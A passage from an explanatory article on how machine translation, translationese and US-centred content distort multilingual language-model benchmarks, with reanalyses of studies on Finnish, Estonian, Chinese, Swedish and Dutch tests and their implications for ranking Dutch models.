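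An error in the translation lowered the chance of a right answer by 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on which of four language models had marked the errors. For items that the model being tested had answered correctly in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points. Problems in the English original lowered the chance by about 3.5 points, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

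GPT-5.2 had marked errors in 63% of the cases. Multiplying that by its estimated drop of 6.8 points gives an overall loss of about 4.3 points. In the formula, e is high and the difference between a and g is small, so most errors barely affect the score, but a few probably affect it a lot. One of these is in a Slovenian item, where the answer options "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" were translated identically.

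By Thellmann and colleagues' counts, the models got 73.0% right in English and 58.9% in translation, a gap of 14 points. Marked errors account for a little under a third of that gap. The rest is some mix of weaker ability in the other languages and faults that GPT-5.2 missed.

The gap is also a poor measure of translation quality. It was largest for ARC, at 18 points, and smallest for GSM8K, at 11. Yet the four models had marked errors in 40% of their checks of ARC translations, compared with 60% for GSM8K.

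The 4.3-point estimate leaves out HellaSwag, the worst-translated of the EU20 tests. Thellmann and colleagues excluded it because its deliberately odd endings make it hard to say what counts as a problem in the English. The estimate is also a correlation. Controlling for the English answer helps, but items with errors may differ from clean ones in other ways, such as length.

### Maths problems in French and Bengali

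Peter and colleagues at Google found a much larger effect in MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems professionally translated into ten languages. They first ran eleven models on the published version with the usual scoring software. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, which would suggest it is much worse at maths in French.

Part of the trouble was that the scoring software is written for English number formatting. It deletes commas, treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. A model that answers "2.000", meaning two thousand, is scored as if it had answered 2. Dutch writes two thousand the same way, so a Dutch version would have this problem too. Handling the number format correctly raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points.

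Faulty questions accounted for another 8.4 points, or 21 of the 250. In the German version, a question about how many girls are not in the girl scouts had lost its "not", and an orange that should cost "5 less" than a watermelon cost five times less. These were human translations, which shows that human translation does not guarantee accuracy.

The table shows the scores of five of the models before and after both corrections.

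| Model | French, before | French, after | Bengali, before | Bengali, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 99.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.4 | 100.0 | 95.6 | 99.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 91.2 | 98.8 | 90.4 | 96.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.8 | 98.0 | 45.2 | 91.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79.2 | 93.2 | 74.0 | 85.6 |

The faults changed the ranking. In French, GPT-5 came tenth of the eleven models, 11 points behind DeepSeek V3, and the corrections cut the gap to 0.4 points, or one question. In Bengali, the larger Gemma model scored almost 30 points below the smaller one, mainly because Gemma often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, which the software couldn't read. After the corrections, the larger model was ahead. A fault that depends on a model's writing habits makes g differ between models.

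The corrected scores are probably somewhat too high. Peter and colleagues retranslated a question whenever most of the strong models got it wrong, and kept retranslating or rewording it until models could solve it. They would have done the same to a sound question that happened to be hard in French. They also reworded 22 of the English questions. The method itself therefore closed some of the gap, though this objection doesn't apply to the improvement from reading numbers correctly.

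### One Finnish test in two translations

The most direct way to measure the effect of machine translation is to have people translate the same test and compare the scores. *Comparing Human and Machine Translations of Generative Language Model Evaluation Datasets* (Bijl de Vroe, Stampoulidis and colleagues, 2025) did this for the 1,172 test questions of ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC. The machine version came from DeepL, which had translated the answers without the questions as context.

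A translation company that specialises in Nordic languages produced the human version. A native speaker judged a significant portion of the first delivery poor, and the company had to revise the whole set. The researchers then tested seven models from the three families trained especially for Finnish. The software compared the length-normalised probabilities of the full answers.

| Model | Human translation | Machine translation | Points lost |
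|---|---|---|---|
| Poro 34B | 41.4 | 36.9 | 4.5 |
| Poro 34B Chat | 39.7 | 39.1 | 0.6 |
| Viking 13B | 38.7 | 32.9 | 5.8 |
| Viking 7B | 36.3 | 32.6 | 3.7 |
| Ahma-7B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 3.1 |
| Ahma-3B | 32.4 | 30.7 | 1.7 |
| Ahma-3B Instruct | 32.3 | 31.0 | 1.3 |

Every model scored lower on the machine translation, and larger models beat smaller ones in both versions. Bijl de Vroe and colleagues conclude that machine translation is good enough for comparing Finnish models on short multiple-choice questions.

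The losses are uneven, though, running from 0.6 to 5.8 points. Machine translation also shrank the gap between the two Viking models from 2.4 points to 0.3. A few bad items can't easily explain Viking 13B's loss of 5.8 points. If 20% of the questions were damaged, the formula implies that the model got less than 10% of those right, far worse than guessing. More likely, the wording affected many questions that a reader would call acceptable. Because the software scored whole answers, a slightly unusual word could make a model get the item wrong.

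Bijl de Vroe and colleagues were surprised that the chat versions of Poro and Ahma-3B did worse than the versions without chat training on the human translation, but better on the machine translation. They suggest that chat training pulls a model towards the language of machine translation. Poro's chat data fits that idea, because Poro itself had translated much of it from English.

But the evidence for the reversal is weak. On the human translation, the two Ahma-3B models are 0.1 points apart, which is one question. The Poro models are 1.7 points apart, but a score near 40% on this many questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The reversal also depends on length normalisation. With plain probabilities instead, Poro's chat version is ahead on both translations, and Ahma's is ahead only on the human one.

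### Rankings in other comparisons

Rankings also stay mostly the same in larger comparisons. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, compares human and machine translations of its questions. Every model scored lower on average with the machine translations, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Three pairs of neighbouring models swapped places, but the scores in each pair were too close to tell apart.

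*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports something similar for RECON, a test for LLM judges, which are language models that rate the output of other models. The paper compares a raw machine translation with a human-corrected version, using a statistical test for paired scores. Only one model, a Llama model with extra training, showed a significant difference. That difference was small and might not remain significant after a correction for running many tests. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the two versions are equal, but it makes a large effect unlikely.

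Thellmann and colleagues also used their regression to predict what each model would have scored if no translation had contained an error. Ranking the models by these predicted scores gave almost the same order as the real scores, with a correlation above 0.999.

That result is weaker than it looks, because all eight models share a single β_T in the regression. The regression therefore assumes that an error hurts every model about equally, and the formula for damaged items already implies that the order holds in that case. Testing whether errors hurt some models more would require a separate β_T for each model. Thellmann and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and warn that absolute scores are still too low, by 1 to 4.6 points depending on the model and on who marked the errors.

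### Faults that make items easier

The translation faults described so far mostly lower scores, but a fault can also raise them. In the previous section, the wrong Dutch article pointed to the right answer, and Yukhymenko and colleagues found a similar clue in Ukrainian verb endings. In both cases g is higher than a.

One Estonian test has examples of both kinds. In *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025) had a translation student and a professional translator put all 1,767 WinoGrande test items into Estonian, then compared the result with translations by OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

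In one test sentence, a girl ate less beans than meat because the ___ made her full. English "made" goes with either noun, but the machine translation used a singular verb, so only "meat" fits and a model can choose it without understanding the sentence. The same problem can arise in Dutch, where *gaf* ("gave") is singular and *gaven* is plural. The human translators rephrased the sentence so that both nouns fit grammatically.

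Another item says that someone prefers her own necklace to her friend's bracelet because the ___ is cheap. In English, "cheap" suggests poor quality, so the answer is the bracelet. The usual Estonian word, *odav*, mainly means low in price, which could be a reason to prefer the necklace. A literal translation would make the item harder, so the translators used a word for "tacky".

Overall, the Estonian faults lowered scores. Models did notably worse on the machine translations than on the human one, and a long prompt with advice about Estonian helped only a little. Up to 15.2% of the comparable items had lost their original meaning. Translation quality wasn't the only difference between the versions, because the human translators also repaired 89 items that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled in English and adapted 53 to Estonian life.

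It isn't always clear which items are damaged. Two people answered the Estonian items. One marked 22 as undecidable and the other marked 106, but only eight items were marked by both.

When a test contains faults of both kinds, they can cancel out. Take Model 1 from the earlier example, which gets 80% of sound items right. Suppose that 10% of the items have become harder, so that it gets 60% of those, and another 10% give away the answer, so that it gets them all:

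```
0.80 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.80
```

A fifth of the test is faulty, yet its average score is the same as on a clean translation, so comparing the two averages would not reveal the faults.

In the Finnish test, Poro 34B Chat scored only 0.6 points lower on the machine translation than on the human one, a net loss of about seven questions after gains and losses on individual questions. It missed one question because of DeepL's clumsy Finnish for "The Moon is covered with many craters", but answered it correctly in the human version. In a question about chameleons, DeepL translated "hunt for food" with the verb for human hunting, while the human translator chose the rarer verb for predators. The model answered correctly only with DeepL's wrong but more common verb. It also recognised "tectonic plates" in DeepL's version but not the more technical term that the human translator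 used.

This makes model scores a doubtful way to judge a translation. Yukhymenko and colleagues preferred an older Bulgarian WinoGrande to their own because models scored higher on it, but grammatical clues could also have raised those scores.

### A Chinese attempt to separate the two effects

Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, tried to measure both effects in a Chinese translation of MMLU. Their definition amounts to this:

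```
translated score − score on naturally worded items = gain from English cues − loss from changed meaning
```

An English cue is a trace of the original, such as English sentence structure, that helps a model find the answer. Researchers cannot directly observe the score on naturally worded items, so they approximated it in several ways.

Lin and colleagues had DeepSeek translate the Chinese items, including some on reading comprehension, back into English. They then gave three OpenAI models both the original English and the back-translated version. On average, the models scored 2.2 points higher on the original, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 4.4. Without one model that often returned empty replies, the difference was 1.5 points and the interval included zero. Translating back also adds errors, as Lin and colleagues point out, so even a solid difference wouldn't show that the models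 had used English cues.

They then kept the question, options and answer fixed and had DeepSeek rewrite 119 translated items in more natural Chinese. If models were relying on English cues, the rewriting should have lowered their scores. Instead, five models scored 2.5 points higher on average, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.1. On the 46 items that both human checkers approved, the gain was only 0.9 points.

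Lin and colleagues put more weight on the difference between items. Scores rose by 10.3 points on items they had labelled as having a lot of English residue and fell by 1.5 points on those with little. But they had based the labels on the models' answers, not on the wording. They labelled an item high-residue if the three OpenAI models all solved it in English and at least one failed it in Chinese, and low-residue if all three solved it in both languages. A model that failed an item partly through bad luck will tend to do better on a second version, while models that all solved an item can only match that result or do worse. Some of the difference would therefore appear even if the rewriting had no effect.

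Prompt details mattered as much as the translation. An early run accidentally printed the option letters twice, as in "A. A.", and seemed to show that rewriting helped some groups of models more than others. That pattern disappeared once Lin and colleagues fixed the bug. After the fix, one Chinese model, GLM-4.5, gave a readable answer letter on only 34% of the rewritten items.

The study therefore doesn't establish that English cues inflate Chinese scores. Individual items, like the Estonian one about beans, are still better evidence of inflation because the clue is visible in the grammar.

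### Relying on a ranking of Dutch models

*MultiLoKo* and the Finnish study both accept machine translation for comparing models, while Peter and colleagues and Ojastu and colleagues warn against trusting the results. Much of this disagreement arises because they use the scores for different purposes. The Finnish study compares models within one language, where a loss in score that all models share cancels out. Peter and colleagues compare languages, and the faults don't cancel out because the French and English versions have different ones. A claim like "this model is 14 points worse in Dutch than in English" therefore needs a much better translation than "this model is better at Dutch ARC than that one".

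A translated Dutch test can usually separate models that are far apart. In Vanroy's results for Fietje, Mistral scored 7.6 points above GEITje on translated ARC. The models that checked EU20 found errors in about 27% of ARC items across all languages. If the Dutch version Vanroy used had the same error rate, and the two models were equally good on sound items, then by the formula Mistral would need to be 28 points better than GEITje on the damaged items to get its lead. That is unlikely, since both models scored not far above guessing. Damaged items may have widened the gap but probably didn't create it.

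Zephyr led GEITje by only 2 points on the 2023 leaderboard. With the same share of damaged items, a 7-point difference in g would be enough to produce that lead. The Finnish results suggest that differences of this size are common, so translation faults alone could have decided which model came first.

Translation faults are likely to affect two versions of the same model, trained on the same languages, in similar ways. They may affect an English-centred model and a Dutch-adapted one differently, and Dutch developers most often want to compare models of these two kinds. Anyone who has the results for each item can test whether faults affect the ranking by recomputing it on only the items that Dutch speakers have approved and checking whether the order changes.

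Good translation into a widely spoken language doesn't guarantee accurate absolute scores. Thellmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study of the Spanish MMLU by Plaza and colleagues, in which mistranslations lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 6% to 13%. Translation systems have less Dutch text than Spanish to learn from, so there is no reason to assume that Dutch tests contain far fewer translation errors.

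For poorly served languages, even the ranking of models is in doubt. As e approaches 1, the observed score approaches g, and the test measures mainly how well a model handles bad translations. The linguists found no valid items in the Icelandic HellaSwag, so it could easily rank models differently from a test in good Icelandic.

Machine-translated tests may also overestimate models, especially in languages with little data, as Choenni and colleagues (2024) found in work cited by Thellmann and colleagues. Newer translation systems should help. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are now old, and a current model might lose the meaning of far fewer Estonian items.

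With a flawless translation, e would be zero and the score would equal a. A Dutch ARC would then test science more accurately, but models still wouldn't have to write any Dutch. Even with the human translation, the Finnish study ranked its seven models without any of them writing a sentence of Finnish.

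## Translated-sounding language in tests and in model output

A Dutch translation can be free of errors and still not read like something a Dutch person would write. The reason is usually translationese, a term Martin Gellerstam introduced in 1986 in a study of Swedish novels translated from English. Translationese isn't necessarily a sign of a bad translation.

It has two sources. Translating changes a text whatever the languages, because translations tend to use simpler words and sentences, spell more things out and stick to conventional phrasing. The source language also leaves marks of its own, which researchers call interference. These constructed examples show interference from English in grammatical Dutch:

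- *Er is een gek ding gebeurd* for "A strange thing happened". Most people would say *Er is iets geks gebeurd*. Gellerstam noticed the same use of "thing" in translated Swedish.
- *Mijn zus is een lerares* for "My sister is a teacher". Dutch usually drops the article before a profession: *Mijn zus is lerares*.
- *Sluit de deur, alsjeblieft* for "Close the door, please". At home, people would sooner say *Doe de deur even dicht*. English has no real equivalent of the softening word *even*, so a translator can easily leave it out.

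Nobody would notice one missing *even*. Over many pages, though, a text with too few of these small words differs measurably from ordinary Dutch.

### Signs that software can count

The best-known measure is the type-token ratio, which shows how varied the vocabulary is:

```
type-token ratio = number of different words / total number of words
```

*De kat zag de hond en de hond zag de kat* has 11 words, 5 of them different, so its ratio of different words to total words is 0.45. Longer texts repeat more words and get lower ratios, so the measure only works for comparing texts of similar length.

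Other signs are better at revealing a translation. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, list how often a 2015 study by Volansky and colleagues could tell translated from original text using one sign at a time:

| Sign | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average sentence length | 65% |
| Average word length | 66% |
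| Type-token ratio | 72% |
| Punctuation | 81% |
| Frequency of each function word (in Dutch, words like *de*, *van* and *ook*) | 96% |
| Sequences of three word classes, such as article, adjective, noun | 98% |
| Sequences of three words with at least two function words | 100% |

Readers hardly notice the strongest signs of translated text. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) cites research in which classifiers recognised translated text better than professional translators did.

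### A possible circle for Dutch models

Translationese could distort Dutch benchmark results in a circle:

1. Developers tune a model on Dutch that a machine translated from English or that another model wrote. Vanroy documents this for Fietje.
2. The model picks up the phrasing of that text. Researchers have tested this for Swedish, but for Dutch it is conjecture.
3. The developers test the model on machine-translated questions, and it scores a little higher because the wording is familiar. A 2020 experiment found such an effect with older models. For today's Dutch models this is also conjecture.
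4. The model writes translated-sounding Dutch, but its score doesn't suffer. This follows from the scoring, which looks only at letters or labels.
5. The good score encourages developers to use the same kind of data for the next model. This is a guess about how developers behave.

Fietje learned to follow instructions from 201,579 conversations. GPT-4 generated nearly all of them, and the rest came from the Dutch version of Belebele, the translated reading test. For the chat version, Vanroy added 18,653 pairs of replies, one preferred and one unwanted. In some pairs, GPT-4 chose between its own reply and GEITje's, partly on the quality of the Dutch. In the rest, GPT-4's reply always counted as the better one. Fietje therefore learned to imitate whatever habits GPT-4 had in Dutch. In the news article study, translators judged that 16% of the problems they marked in machine-written articles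 clearly came from English.

In the same paper, Vanroy warns that machine-translated tests such as ARC and Global MMLU "may inadvertently favor some models", because traces of translation benefit models trained on similar data. In 2023 he had suspected that such tests favour models trained mainly on English. If familiarity with synthetic Dutch helped most, GEITje Ultra should have had an advantage over Mistral on the translated tests, but Mistral scored higher on both. That result fits the 2023 suspicion better, although Mistral may just be better at science and general knowledge questions. Vanroy didn't test either explanation.

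### Swedish models that lost their feel for idiom

Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly*, tested whether tuning on translated text changes the phrasing that a model prefers. One set of sentence pairs, taken from a Swedish book about translated-sounding language, contrasts *Låt oss ta en titt*, a literal "Let us take a look", with the more natural *Kom så kollar vi* ("Come, then we'll check"). Another set contrasts Swedish idioms with slightly altered versions, such as comparing apples with oranges, as in English, instead of with pears. Dutch also uses pears (*appels met peren vergelijken*), so the same pair would work in Dutch.

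The software checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability, as in BLiMP-NL. Models learned idiomatic phrasing more slowly than grammar. When Kunz then tuned them on instructions machine-translated from English, their grammar scores fell slightly, but their scores for idiomatic Swedish dropped sharply early in the tuning. A Dutch model could probably become less idiomatic in the same way with little change in its score on Dutch CoLA.

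Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026), in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, give figures for a Swedish counterpart of the Dutch-adapted models, AI Sweden's version of Llama 3 8B. They used a selection of the book's pairs in which both sentences were equally long and people agreed on the better one. These are the shares of pairs in which each model preferred the idiomatic sentence:

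| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 8B | 57% | 59% |
| AI Sweden's Llama 3 8B | 81% | 59% |

The tuned Swedish model did no better than the tuned model without extra Swedish training. The drop was much smaller, from 57% to 53%, on a new set of 600 lines from English subtitles. For each line, the models chose between a machine translation and a more natural alternative by a native speaker. The best of 16 models chose the native speaker's version only 58% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, because the annotator had picked lines where the machine translation sounded translated.

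When Kunz and colleagues showed the models the English line and asked for a translation, the models chose the literal version more often. The base version of AI Sweden's model chose the natural sentence in 43% of cases, down from 57%. This is a disadvantage for anyone who uses a model to translate training data or test questions.

Translated text also affects models earlier in training. In the *Dialects* study, Kunz trained small models on equal amounts of either native English or English translated from one of 24 other languages. With a gigabyte of text, the native model scored 75.4% on an English test of minimal pairs. The model trained on translations from Swedish scored 74.4%, and most others scored 71% to 73%. Like Swedish, Dutch is close to English, so Dutch translated from English may do little damage to a model's grammar. The Swedish results suggest that idiom is a bigger concern.

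### Comparing model output with translations

A model that prefers the more literal of two sentences won't necessarily write that way. Valentini and colleagues examined text that models wrote in German, Spanish, Greek, Pashto and English. For most languages they used European Parliament proceedings, cut into passages of about 2,000 tokens. For German and Spanish, half the passages were by native speakers and half were human translations from English.

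They trained a classifier for each language to tell the two apart, using signs like those in the earlier table. The training data contained only human work, so the classifiers couldn't learn the quirks of a particular translation program. On new human passages, they were right 99.8% of the time in both German and Spanish, and 87.5% of the time in Pashto, where the passages came largely from Wikipedia.

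Next, they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B the opening sentence of a speech and asked for a continuation in the same style. Each model wrote one continuation directly in the target language and another in English, which Google Translate then translated. For comparison, both models also translated English speeches written by people. The table shows how many passages the classifier labelled as translated.

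| Text | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, writing directly | 60.2% | 56.6% |
| Llama, writing directly | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| English speeches translated by Gemini | 100% | 99.6% |
| English speeches translated by Llama | 100% | 95.3% |

Text that the models wrote directly looked translated far less often than real translations, but still much more often than native speech. The classifiers flagged fewer passages in Greek and Pashto than in German and Spanish, even though the models had less training text in Greek and Pashto. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the web contains more translations from English into German and Spanish, or that languages similar to English are more open to its influence. Dutch resembles German in both respects, so its results would probably be closer to the German ones.

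The classifier doesn't measure fluency. Llama's Spanish looked more translated when Llama wrote it directly than when Llama wrote in English and Google Translate translated the text. This is probably because Llama used the article *el* less than half as often as people or Gemini did. The classifier treated frequent use of *el* as a sign of translation, so a fault in Llama's Spanish may have made it look more native.

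In German, the word *auch* ("also") was the strongest single sign of native text, while *äußerst* ("extremely") was a sign of translation. The models avoided *äußerst* but used *auch* about as rarely as translators do. Genre may explain part of this, because native speakers' parliamentary speeches are spoken language, and a model may write more formally than people talk.

Human readers detected less translated-sounding language than the classifier did. One native speaker per language, from the research team, labelled 60 separate sentences as translated or not. The German annotator flagged none of Gemini's sentences and 37.5% of Llama's. The Spanish annotator flagged 28.6% for both models. The percentages are very rough, since 37.5% is probably three sentences out of eight and 28.6% two out of seven. The comparison also favoured the classifier because it could count words over a whole passage,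 while the annotators judged single sentences. When the annotators gave reasons, they mostly pointed to unusual words or combinations of words.

Valentini and colleagues leave open why the models' text resembles translation. Models may process other languages partly through English, or they may imitate the translations in their training data. In *Lost in Literalism* (2025), annotators found a lot of translationese in translations from every model they checked, and according to Kunz and colleagues, the study traced it to the training data. Valentini and colleagues propose studying models whose training data is public. Fietje would suit this fairly well because Vanroy published all its Dutch training data, although Microsoft hasn't disclosed the training data for Phi 2, the model Fietje is based on.

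### Vocabulary in English-to-Dutch translations

Evidence on Dutch itself comes from Shterionov, van Helleman and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Diversity and Homogenisation in Generative AI Translation*. They had four models translate 1,000 English sentences each from news, poetry and literature, then compared the results with human Dutch. These are the type-token ratios:

| Dutch text | News | Poetry | Literature |
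|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.232 | 0.338 | 0.206 |
| GPT-4o | 0.225 | 0.302 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 0.223 | 0.303 | 0.208 |
| Jamba 1.5 Large | 0.227 | 0.288 | 0.209 |
| mBART, an older model | 0.211 | 0.270 | 0.197 |

In news, GPT-4o's vocabulary was about 3% less varied than that of the human text, and in literature there was practically no difference. The gap was large in poetry because the human poems were Dutch originals, while the models were translating English translations of them back into Dutch.

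The sentences came without their surrounding text, and each had only one human version. Shterionov and colleagues point out that a model that has learned from many writers can use a wider vocabulary than any one of them. Matching the human ratio therefore doesn't make a translation sound native.

Automatic quality scores for translations didn't track how varied the vocabulary was. GPT-4o got the best quality scores in all three genres. In literature, DeepSeek had the most varied vocabulary on two of the three standard measures, ahead of the human text, but ranked third of the four models for quality. A developer who picks a translation model by quality score could therefore get less varied Dutch than another model would produce.

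The researchers also trained a classifier to identify the source of each sentence. It recognised human text more reliably than it told GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Jamba apart, which suggests that these three models write similar Dutch. But the researchers had first removed very common words, probably including many of the function words that are useful for recognising translations, so the classifier may have missed some differences.

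### Gains on translated tests

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, tested whether training on translated text raises scores on translated tests. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one copy of XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, on the original English examples and another on the same examples machine-translated into Finnish and back.

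Existing tests in other languages were all translations, so native speakers wrote 2,490 new items in Spanish, which were then translated into English. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Test items | Trained on original English | Trained on English translated via Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| English, original | 90.5 | 89.7 |
| Spanish, original | 81.0 | 80.8 |
| Spanish, translated by people | 85.5 | 86.5 |
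| English, translated by people | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| English, translated by machine | 78.5 | 79.2 |

The model trained on translated text did better on every translated test and slightly worse on both original ones. This is the best evidence for the third step of the circle, where familiar wording raises the score. The gains are only about one point, so they would affect a ranking only when models are very close.

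Translation may also affect models in ways that have little to do with phrasing. Artetxe and colleagues found that translating paired sentences separately leaves them with fewer words in common. Models trained on original text rely heavily on shared words, and models trained on translations learn to rely on them less. A multiple-choice question and its options can also share fewer words if a machine translates them separately. But Artetxe and colleagues trained their models on the task itself, whereas Fietje learned from general conversations, so the effect may be weaker for Dutch chat models.

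### Native and translated instructions

Training data can make a model worse without a translated test showing it. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, tuned eight base models in Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each language they used either instructions that volunteers had written in that language or an equal number translated from English. Each set had just under 4,000 examples for Spanish and Chinese, and 423 for Russian. They made one translated version with Google Translate and another with the language model Command R.

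The table shows two of the 7-billion-parameter models. The "translated" columns give the average for the two translated versions. Open questions have a maximum of 250 points, and the other scores are percentages.

| Test | Origin and answer format | Qwen 1.5, native | Qwen 1.5, translated | Gemma, native | Gemma, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU (Chinese knowledge) | native, multiple choice | 72.3 | 68.0 | 48.7 | 47.4 |
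| TyDi QA (Russian questions) | native, short answer | 37.0 | 30.7 | 33.6 | 32.6 |
| XQuAD (reading) | translated, short answer | 34.9 | 23.5 | 17.4 | 14.7 |
| Open questions, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | translated, free text | 187.5 | 135.0 | 216.5 | 153.7 |
| MGSM (maths) | translated, worked answer | 40.9 | 39.5 | 32.5 | 35.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | translated, multiple choice | 50.2 | 49.7 | 52.5 | 53.8 |

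Models trained on native instructions and models trained on translated ones scored similarly on MMLU and MGSM. Someone who tested only with translated MMLU would conclude that translated instructions are as good as native ones. In Spanish and Chinese, a professional human translation of MMLU gave nearly the same scores as the machine translation, so a better translation of the test didn't reveal the difference either.

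Native tests and tests with written answers did show a difference, but the evidence from open questions is weak. With Command R+ as the judge, only large models did better on the translated questions when tuned on native data, and only slightly. On questions originally asked in Spanish, Russian or Chinese, native data gave no advantage with either judge. The judges also gave each reply a general score, so even the large gap doesn't measure fluency.

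Chen and colleagues conclude that missing local knowledge does more harm than faulty translation. They translated the native Chinese instructions into English and back, which added translation faults but kept the Chinese subject matter. Models tuned on this text beat those tuned on translated English instructions in all ten comparisons on CMMLU. The same approach with Russian instructions won six out of ten on TyDi QA. The CMMLU result is to be expected, because a multiple-choice test about China rewards knowledge of China.

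Tuning in smaller steps helped in some cases. When Chen and colleagues made the training steps a hundred times smaller, Qwen's XQuAD score rose from about 23 to 30 with translated data but fell from 35 to 31 with native data. Dutch developers who have only translated instructions could try this, but would need to check that the model still learns to follow instructions.

### English influence in ordinary Dutch

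One objection is that there is no pure Dutch to compare with, so a model using translated-sounding expressions writes the way some native speakers do. Dutch readers grow up with translated novels and subtitles, and many work partly in English. Some people still dislike *aan het eind van de dag* in the sense of "ultimately", while others use it every day. Flemish speakers may say *zich aan iets verwachten*, modelled on French *s'attendre à*, where someone from the Netherlands would say *iets verwachten*.

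Researchers accept much of this. Kunz notes that a speaker's age, region and exposure to English affect what sounds natural. Shterionov and colleagues cite evidence that words typical of chatbots are turning up in human speech, so the difference between human and machine writing is also changing.

Judging a single phrase is partly a matter of taste, so not every anglicism should be treated as an error. But few Dutch speakers would defend *appels met sinaasappels vergelijken*. Taste also doesn't explain the German results, because the classifier learned from texts by native speakers and nobody had to decide which words were good German.

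The suspected bias in Dutch tests can be checked without deciding whether anglicisms are acceptable. A developer could tune two copies of the same base model, one on instructions written by Dutch speakers and one on translated instructions, then give both a translated test and a native one. If the copy tuned on translations did better only on the translated test, that would support Vanroy's worry. Chen and colleagues needed fewer than 4,000 native examples per language, which a group of Dutch volunteers could probably write.

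## Local knowledge that translated tests leave out

A translated question can be accurate and read like native Dutch but still have nothing to do with Dutch speakers. The invented question *Hoeveel senatoren kiest elke staat?* ("How many senators does each state elect?") is natural Dutch, but it tests knowledge of American civics. The answer is two in the United States, whereas the Netherlands has no states and provincial politicians elect its senate.

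Many questions in MMLU, the knowledge test in several Dutch suites, require knowledge specific to the US. Its makers drew on English-language sources, and as Singh, Romanou and colleagues point out in *Global MMLU* (2024), it includes exams in American history, law and accounting. A law question might depend on whether a judge may let a jury hear a certain statement, but Dutch courts don't use juries, and Belgian courts use them only for the most serious crimes. If the answer key gives 212 degrees as the boiling point of water, a Dutch reader has to guess that the unit is Fahrenheit. The instructions for MMLU's section on moral scenarios tell the model to go by US moral standards.

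A high score on these questions is poor evidence that a model can explain Dutch health insurance or the Belgian system of regions and communities. Barth and Rehm conclude that such questions are not meaningful for judging models in European languages. That goes a little too far, since Dutch speakers also ask about American history and benefit from a model that knows it.

### The labels in Global MMLU

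Singh and colleagues measured how much of MMLU depends on knowledge of a particular place. About 200 paid and volunteer annotators read 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each of the 57 subjects, and marked whether a correct answer required knowledge of a culture, a region or an English dialect. At least three people read each question, and a label counted if at least half of them chose it. The researchers call a question "culturally sensitive" if it has any of the three labels and "culturally agnostic" if it has none.

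By this count, 792 questions, or 27.8%, are sensitive. They are very unevenly spread:

| Subject group | Questions read | Culturally sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 650 | 442 (68%) |
| General knowledge | 100 | 64 (64%) |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 (35%) |
| Business | 200 | 36 (18%) |
| Medicine | 350 | 19 (5%) |
| Science and mathematics | 950 | 23 (2%) |

Among the questions with a culture label, 86.5% concern Western culture. Of these Western questions, 73.9% require knowledge about the United States and 8%, the next largest share, about the United Kingdom. Among the questions with a region label, 64.5% concern North America and 20.4% Europe.

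The share of American questions must be smaller than 27.8%, because a question about a European philosopher also counts as sensitive. A Dutch student could well meet such a question at school.

The Dutch version has the labels too, because Singh and colleagues copied them from each English question to its translations. A Dutch developer can therefore report the two groups separately, as Singh and colleagues recommend. Vanroy described the Dutch part of Global MMLU as machine translation that people had edited, but Singh and colleagues list Dutch among the 16 languages with machine translation only. The Global MMLU scores in the Fietje paper were therefore probably measured on unedited Google Translate output.

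### Rankings on sensitive questions

Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on all the labelled questions, then on the agnostic and sensitive questions separately. Compared with the full ranking, an average of 3.4 models changed place on the agnostic questions, moving 3.7 places in total. On the sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models changed place, moving 7.3 places in total. In the group of well-resourced languages that includes Dutch, the averages for sensitive questions were 6.8 models and 9.1 places.

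The size and subject mix of the two groups explain part of this contrast. The agnostic questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them will resemble the full ranking. The sensitive group is smaller, which makes its scores noisier, and more than half of it comes from the humanities. A model that is better at history than at maths will rank higher on those questions, whatever country the history is about. Singh and colleagues also made a smaller set with 200 questions of each kind per language, spread over the same subjects. Rankings still changed more on the sensitive half, but mainly in languages with few resources.

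Kendall's tau gives a better idea of how large such shifts are. It takes every possible pair of models and checks whether two tests put them in the same order:

```
tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs
```

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, near 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, and a total movement of 7.3 places means that roughly four to seven of those pairs have switched order. Tau is therefore between 0.84 and 0.92, so the change in the rankings is modest.

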